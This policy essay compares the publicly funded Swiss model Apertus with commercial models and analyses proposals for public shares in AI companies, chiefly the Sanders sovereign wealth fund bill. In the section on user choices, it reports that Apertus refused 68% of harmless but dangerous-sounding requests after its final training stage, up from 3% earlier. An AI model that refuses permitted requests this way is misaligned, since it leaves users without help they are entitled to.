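| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
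|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Schlag describes the first version of Apertus as competitive with Meta's Llama 3 family, but it was far behind the last Llama 3 model in knowledge and mathematics. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimated it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Apertus 1.5 was a large improvement, but Gemma 4 still beats it on every measure compared, with fewer than half the parameters, and answers questions about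 Switzerland better.

Apertus has a clear lead in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Bilingual raters gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100 for translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. EuroLLM got less than 4, and a model from the French company Mistral got zero. The raters came from the researchers and their professional contacts, but they did not know which model wrote each translation, and the differences are too big for favouritism to explain. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers attributes part of the improvement to its own translation system, according to *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich.

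The best evidence comparing Apertus with a closed model comes from a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Liip, the digital agency that built the chatbot, runs one version on Apertus and another on an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that automatic scoring rated 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers as good, compared with 87% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family OpenAI released that July. The figures for the previous pair of models were 40% and 70%. Apertus improved a great deal, but the gap narrowed only slightly because OpenAI's model improved too.

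On 20 identical questions, Luna won six, Apertus won two, and they tied on 12. When asked who the mayor was, Luna named him, while Apertus replied that the documents it had been given did not include the name. Apertus was at a disadvantage in the test because its version of the chatbot used a weaker search program and passed along half as much text from the city's website, since processing text with Apertus cost about four times as much. Although public money funded Apertus's training, a customer who wants somebody to host it still pays more than OpenAI charges for a better model.

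### How many people use it

Nobody has published a count of Apertus's users. Ibrahim reports that the model had passed four million downloads by September 2026, and that the project's community lead knew of at least 70 organisations running it and more than 100 adapted versions. Downloads are a poor guide to use because one company's servers may fetch the model hundreds of times, while a single copy can serve a whole public administration.

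The canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), journalists at the Basel news site Bajour run Apertus on their own hardware to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Apertus and several other models for South-East Asian languages.

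The available usage figures are small. In the first half of 2026, the Apertus version of the Zurich chatbot gave 1,466 answers, or about eight a day, while the OpenAI version gave 3,935. By September, Liip had not used Apertus in any client's project.

### A free service for everyone else

Few people own a computer that can run the larger Apertus model. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers it through a website. Visitors can chat with the smaller model without logging in and with the larger one through a free account, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Liip says the service runs within Swiss jurisdiction, which matters to people who do not want foreign courts to be able to demand their conversations.

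A publicly owned AI system still needs someone to pay for the chips it runs on. The partners that Public AI lists as suppliers of models and computing include public supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Australia, but also Amazon's cloud business, so the public alternative relies partly on one of the largest technology firms. When the service started in 2025, it said that donated chip time and advertising subsidies supported it, and it hoped that governments would pay in the long run. If the donors left, the model would survive, but people who depend on the free website could lose access to it.

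### Two other kinds of programme

OpenEuroLLM, which is separate from EuroLLM, is a project by 20 universities, companies and computing centres across Europe to build open models for all the EU's official languages. It began in February 2025 with €37.4 million, of which the EU's Digital Europe Programme provided €20.6 million, and runs until 2028. Its early releases were small models for single languages, which are useful to researchers but can't replace a chatbot. A consortium this large can draw on expertise in more languages than any single country would cover, but it has to coordinate 20 partners on a budget that a leading company could spend on one training run.

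The United States has focused on computing. The National AI Research Resource lends researchers and teachers chips, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. In 2023 a federal task force proposed giving it $2.6 billion over six years, but it began in January 2024 as a pilot that depended heavily on contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot has supported several hundred research projects. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads it, offered up to $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

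California's plan is at an earlier stage. A September 2025 law set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might host. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, and the law provided no money to build the cluster.

Programmes like these let more people study and build AI. They do little for people who only want to use it, because the programmes offer them no service and the researchers who borrow the chips decide what to build.

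### What public budgets can buy

Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $190 million, about ten times the computing bill for the first Apertus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion.

The gap in equipment is even wider. Alps has about 11,000 advanced chips. The Abilene data centre has roughly 90 times as much computing power, and OpenAI has other sites. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned to invest about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Their combined investment could reach about $740 billion, which is more than the Swiss AI Initiative's 20 million francs every 20 minutes.

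This comparison overstates the public sector's disadvantage. The companies also use their data centers to serve cloud customers and answer questions from a large part of the world's population. A public laboratory that only trained a model and published it would avoid most of that expense.

"An Airbus for AI" follows this reasoning. Public AI summarises the proposal as a "third way" laboratory at the leading edge, built from existing national laboratories and national champions (large domestic companies that governments favour). Airbus is the aircraft maker that European governments created from 1970 onwards because no single country's industry could compete with Boeing. Ten countries contributing $1 billion each would give the laboratory $10 billion a year. Meta planned to invest more than 14 times that in 2026, but $10 billion would pay for several training runs of the size Amodei described,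 with money left for researchers.

The Airbus analogy is weakest on time. Airbus needed about 30 years to deliver as many planes as Boeing, and it could repay government loans from aircraft that sold for decades. A language model is out of date within months. As the Artificialy engineer told Ibrahim, "Two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months". Governments also bargained over which country would build each part of an Airbus, and they would probably do the same over data centres. A joint laboratory would also leave each country's voters with only a fraction of the control.

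Whether this is worth the money depends on what the model is used for. Ticino's translations need privacy and good Italian, German and French, and an official can check the result. Bajour's reporters can look up every quotation the software finds. A model well below the best is good enough for both, but not for software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Artificialy's head of deep learning places Apertus behind other downloadable models for that kind of work. Such a model would also be a poor choice for protecting a government's networks against attackers who use the best models available.

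Sieker and colleagues want governments to keep at least one fully open model close to the leading commercial ones, alongside smaller specialised models. Schlag, quoted by EPFL, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". These goals differ greatly in cost, and a government should decide which one it is funding.

Instead of training a model, Ticino could run Gemma 4 on its own servers and pay only for the hardware. For many offices that would be the sensible choice today. The best reason to train a public model is to know what went into it, which is why AI Singapore chose Apertus as one of its starting points. A second reason is that Google or Alibaba could stop publishing weights next year, and a country whose researchers had never trained a model would then have to start from nothing.

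### Censorship, politics and delay

A government that owns a chatbot could slant its answers or read people's questions. Schlag warns that whoever serves a model sees every query, and that whoever trains it decides its values and refusals. He is arguing against dependence on foreign companies, but the warning applies equally to a government.

Apertus offers some protection because anyone can test the published model for bias, and a person who distrusts the government can run it on another host or her own computer. But openness does not make a slant easy to find. Xu and colleagues, who built the model, admit that they do not understand its internal behaviour. Private ownership is not a safeguard, because a state can censor a model it does not own. China, for example, requires private companies' chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Independent courts and newspapers probably matter more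 than whether AI is publicly or privately owned.

Politics will also influence what a public laboratory works on, which is sometimes the reason to have one. Romansh has perhaps 60,000 speakers, too few to interest a company that sells subscriptions worldwide, but Switzerland paid for work on it because it is a national language. Political support is also unreliable, as the American case suggests, where the task force proposed $2.6 billion and a much smaller pilot followed. Public projects also compete with one another. For about two weeks during the training of Apertus 1.5, another project needed all of Alps, and the Apertus team could use it only on nights and weekends. Apertus's community lead accepts that people disagree about how much of the country's public computing the project should have.

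The objection with the strongest evidence is that public systems lag behind and go unused. Apertus started far behind its rivals, which keep improving, and it has only dozens of known uses. Its defenders reply that it was meant as a foundation for others to build on, not as a rival to ChatGPT. That is fair, but a foundation does the public little good until enough people build on it. A government could help by using the model in its own offices, as Ticino does, provided it first checks that the model works as well as the alternatives.

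### What a Swiss user can decide

Suppose a teacher in Bern uses Apertus and her brother uses ChatGPT.

| Decision | Her brother, with ChatGPT | The teacher, with Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Which version to use | One that OpenAI still offers | Any published version, if she or her host runs it |
| Who sees the questions | OpenAI | A host she chooses, or nobody if she uses her own computer |
| What trained the model | He can ask for his personal data to be deleted, but cannot inspect the collection | She can inspect the sources, and ask for her data to be left out of the next version |
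| Rules of behaviour | He can read OpenAI's rules and comment on them | She can read the charter and change the behaviour of her own copy, but has no vote on the official text |
| Whether there is a next version, and what it is for | No say | No direct say, but as a citizen she elects the parliament that funds the universities |

The choice of version can greatly affect how cautious a model is. Xu and colleagues tested how often the larger model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It refused 3% of them after the first stage of training in how to answer people, and 68% after the last. Some of the test's requests are reasonable to refuse, but many users would find the final model overcautious. Because the team publishes the intermediate versions, the teacher or her host could go back to an earlier one. Her brother can't do this when OpenAI makes ChatGPT more cautious. But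 if she only uses Public AI's website, she is limited to the versions it offers, much as he is limited to OpenAI's.

Most of her advantages come from openness, so a user in Brazil has them too. A private company that published as much would give its users the same powers. Public ownership adds only the advantage in the last row. The Swiss parliament sets the federal universities' budget, and the government appoints the board that oversees them. Citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, but that process is poorly suited to changing a chatbot's responses.

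More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, who cannot vote in national elections. They include many of the people whose papers Ticino's migration office translates. If Apertus misreads an applicant's birth certificate, she cannot get the mistake corrected by voting or by consulting the published weights. She would need the rights that apply to official decisions generally, to be given reasons and to have the decision reviewed.

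Users have a new way to send the Apertus developers their opinions, but the developers decide what to do with them. In September 2026 the Apertus team agreed to work with Proton, a Swiss company that makes the AI assistant Lumo, and will receive feedback that Proton's users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Users have the least say over the charter, which sets out what the project's leaders currently think a model should do. During training, other AI models, rather than people, judged Apertus's answers against it. ETH and EPFL could give users more say at little cost by letting a panel of residents, including non-citizens, amend the charter before each release.

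## Taking public shares in AI companies

Swiss taxpayers paid for a new model that their universities own. A government can also become part-owner of an existing AI company by buying shares, accepting them as a gift or making the company hand them over. It may keep the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or go to citizens.

Supporters of public shareholdings promise the public both income and control, but some shares bring only one of these, such as Alphabet's non-voting shares or the special share held by Anthropic's founders. The public could also get income from taxes. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggesting taxes on AI companies, or on capital gains, to support people whose work AI replaces. Control is the main reason to prefer shares,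 since taxes don't give the public votes.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on June 18, 2026. Its stated basis is the fair-share argument that companies built AI from humanity's shared writing, art and code. Each large AI company would pay a tax in its own stock, which would leave the Treasury owning half the company.

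The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the hardware inside them, very large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with $199 million in such sales would owe nothing, but it would owe half its stock once it passed the threshold.

The bill requires that the Treasury hold 50% of a company's shares immediately after the company pays. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 new ones to the government, the government would own 50 out of 150, or only a third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares, as the think tank American Action Forum calculates in *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill. Someone who owned 10 of the original 100 shares would still have 10, but her part of the company would fall from 10% to 5%.

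Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but whenever a company later issues shares to investors or staff, it must issue the same number to the government. The public's stake could also rise above half. If the company in the example bought back 20 shares from private owners, the government would hold 100 of the remaining 180, or 56%.

Many of the largest AI developers also have other businesses. The bill gives them 90 days to split off their AI business, so that the public gets half of only that business. The new AI company could not share directors with a company outside AI, lend to it or own part of it, and no company with other lines of business could own the AI company. Google would therefore have 90 days to decide whether a search engine that writes answers with Gemini is an AI business. Because Amazon has other businesses, it would probably have to sell its stake in Anthropic or move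 it into a separate AI company.

### Where $1,000 a year would come from

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The multiplication is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for some 340 million people.

It is much less clear that the fund would have $350 billion to pay. Under the bill, payouts cannot depend on selling shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. To provide the fund with $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half of the shares and would receive the same dividend per share. If the companies paid dividends worth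 1% of their value instead of 5%, each American would get about $206.

A $7 trillion fund also implies that the AI businesses are together worth $14 trillion. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June, so half of it would supply only about 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chip designers such as Nvidia and the AI divisions of the largest technology companies. The $7 trillion estimate uses valuations from before the tax, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could lawfully put other goals ahead of profit.

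Congress would have to approve the payouts, and it could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of sending cheques.

### Seven commissioners with half the votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. One commissioner would represent labour, but no seat would be reserved for users. Others would need experience in privacy, AI or managing large funds. At most four commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies they oversee.

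The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on the companies' boards could pursue these goals even at other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report on what happens in the boardrooms. The boardroom reporting requirement seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it covers commissioners who sit on company boards, which another clause forbids.

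In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article published before the bill appeared, Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on each board. The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At a company with one class of shares and thousands of small shareholders, that could mean the whole board. If the owners of 80% of the private half voted, the commission would have 50 votes for every 40 of theirs, and under the usual rules it would win every seat.

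The public would gain voting power even where founders hold special shares, because the government must receive an equal number of shares of every class. Anthropic, for example, would have to create a second Class F share. If the two shares evenly split that class's 50.1% of the general vote, the commission would hold 50% of the vote, with 25.05% from its Class F share and 24.95% from ordinary shares. The founders' Class F share would carry only 25.05%. If the government received only ordinary shares, the founders could still outvote it on everything.

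Special powers to appoint directors would be harder to divide. With a second Class T share, Anthropic's trust and the commission might have to agree on each of the four directors the trust now elects alone. With a second Class N share, OpenAI's foundation could likewise need the commission's agreement on nearly all of OpenAI's directors. Each company wrote its charter for a single such share, so courts would probably have to decide what happens when the two holders disagree.

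### Smaller offers, and events since June

OpenAI proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. Sam Altman later suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and reports that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year.

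The plan would cost taxpayers nothing but would bring them little. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. Holding 5% of the ordinary votes would also give the public little influence, because the foundation chooses the company's directors.

OpenAI might gain more than the public from its proposal to donate 5% of its shares to a US sovereign wealth fund. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, reports that the Financial Times described one purpose as good relations with the administration. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

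President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would soon discuss the idea with AI companies. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

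None of these plans seems to have produced a public stake in a leading AI developer by early December 2026. The Sanders bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later step. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some public pension funds to profit from Anthropic's listing long before any of the national proposals took effect.

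The government has also bought into many other companies. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that no agency publishes an official list. By December 1 the number was 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The article also cites a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. A later government would inherit these shares. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how to use the shares for their own goals.

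### How many Americans want this

In July, newspapers reported that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give up half their stock. The figure comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which the polling firm Verasight ran on June 18 and 19, naming no outside sponsor. Verasight told 849 adults that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported this. Of these adults, 21% supported it strongly and 48% somewhat.

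Another 841 people got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favour. With groups this small, chance could explain the five-point gap. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The question did not mention a commission, presidential appointments or government votes on company boards, so it measured support for public ownership more than support for government control. It also offered no "don't know" option, though 35% chose that option when the same survey asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) also raises the effect of the wording and objections about property rights and investment. The result shows that the idea appeals to people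 of both parties, but it is weak evidence that they would support this bill after hearing the arguments against it.

### What public owners do with votes and income

Norway's oil fund, worth more than $2 trillion, is the best-known public shareholder. It owns small parts of thousands of companies and is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. The fund publishes its votes before shareholders' meetings and sometimes opposes management. It voted against Elon Musk's pay at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, but other shareholders approved it both times. The Norwegian government spends part of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget instead of sending payments to citizens.

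Alaska does send its residents cheques, and by the bill's figures each person received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Politics explains some of the variation. Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the money each year. Sanders's payments would need Congress's approval in much the same way.

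Alaska's fund is also far larger per person. It holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the Sanders bill, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. The proposed AI fund would hold about $20,600 for each American. Alaska paid only $1,000 per person in 2025 because it spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services. To match that payment from a fund one sixth the size per person, Congress would have to spend nearly all of what it draws on cheques.

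The US stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little control a large shareholding can bring. In August 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion of promised grants into about 10% of the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel had already suspended its dividend, so the public could gain only if the shares rose, which they did. The government could already put pressure on Intel without a stake. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that its chief executive resign.

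A single "golden share" gave the government more control over U.S. Steel. The administration required the share as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in 2025. It pays no dividend but lets the president veto particular decisions, such as closing plants. That September, the administration used it to stop the company from winding down work at a plant in Illinois. A similar share in an AI company could let a public body veto decisions such as a sale or the release of a dangerous model. The government would earn nothing from the company's profits, so it would have less reason to be lenient with the company.

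### Owning companies and regulating them

The most serious objection to the Sanders bill is that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating AI companies it partly owns. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government cannot stay neutral towards such companies because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Some people closer to Sanders's aims agree. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public shareholdings would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hinder the companies, though it does not reject such shareholdings outright.

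Governments already have some of this motive because they tax profits. Suppose a safety rule costs an AI company $10 billion in profit. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the government loses $2.1 billion. If it also owns half the company, it loses half of the remaining $7.9 billion too, which brings its total loss to $6.05 billion, almost three times as much. Voters who expected a cheque every year might also oppose the rule.

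As safeguards, the bill requires the commission to promote safety and bars its members from owning AI shares. This could work for the commissioners, but the members of Congress who write safety laws would still have up to $350 billion a year to spend. Norway has faced a similar problem with its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

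Competition could suffer as well. American Action Forum argues that companies might use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep new rivals out. One owner would also hold half of each of OpenAI, Anthropic and their main American competitors. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate rivals, but gives all the commission's representatives the same goals, so a court would find it hard to tell whether the boards had coordinated or had reached the same conclusion separately.

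### Who chooses the commissioners

A president whose party controlled Congress could shape the commission through lists of friendly candidates. The limit of four members per party would not prevent this, because the other three could be independents who agree with the president. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But federal law protects members of the Federal Trade Commission in almost the same words, and Trump still dismissed two of them in March 2025. A hostile president might therefore gain half the votes in every large American AI company.

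Defenders of the bill can rightly reply that seven Senate-confirmed members who publish their votes are more accountable than a company's founders, but each founder controls only one company. A safer design would have several bodies, including some outside Washington, each appoint some of the members, and would stagger the terms so that no single president could fill every seat.

### Money and companies that might go elsewhere

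The continuing part of the tax would make it expensive for AI companies to raise money. Suppose a company is worth $900 million after paying the tax, with the fund and the private owners holding $450 million each. A new investor puts in $100 million, which raises the company's value to $1 billion. The fund must still own half, or $500 million, and the investor expects $100 million worth of shares. That leaves the earlier private owners with $400 million, $50 million less than before. They would break even only if the company turned the new $100 million into $200 million of value.

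Companies could borrow instead, but young ones without profits often cannot. Under the bill, an American AI company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still count as American if its shareholders stayed mostly the same, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The bill would do little about companies that began in another country, and founders might start their next laboratory in Toronto or London. Leaving is not easy, though, because so many data centres, researchers and customers are in the United States.

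Sanders might accept some loss of investment, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A smaller levy, or one that exempted shares sold to raise new money, would deter less investment. Neither change would answer DeHaven's objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned. The reply to that objection depends on whether the fair-share argument succeeds.

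### What a user would gain

Under the Sanders bill, an American who uses ChatGPT would have a very indirect say in how it behaves. She helps elect a president and senators, who would choose commissioners. The commissioners would help choose directors, who supervise the managers who decide ChatGPT's behavior. A subscriber in Dublin would have no such say, although her subscription would help pay Americans' dividends.

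| Decision about ChatGPT | With a 5% public stake | With half the shares, under the Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | No change | Public directors could press for changes on safety |
| Advertising | No change | Public directors could oppose it, but it could add to the fund's income |
| Withdrawal of a model | No change | None of the commission's five goals clearly covers it |
| Sale of the company | A small vote | The commission could probably block it |

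A 5% stake would give users no practical say over how a system behaves. Half the shares could give American citizens a collective check on decisions such as a sale or a dangerous release, if the commission stayed independent. But citizens' interests can differ from users', and the fund would gain from decisions about advertising and prices that many users dislike. To give users a say, the bill would need to reserve seats on the commission for them, or require the commission to ask a random panel of users about default behaviour and follow its answers.
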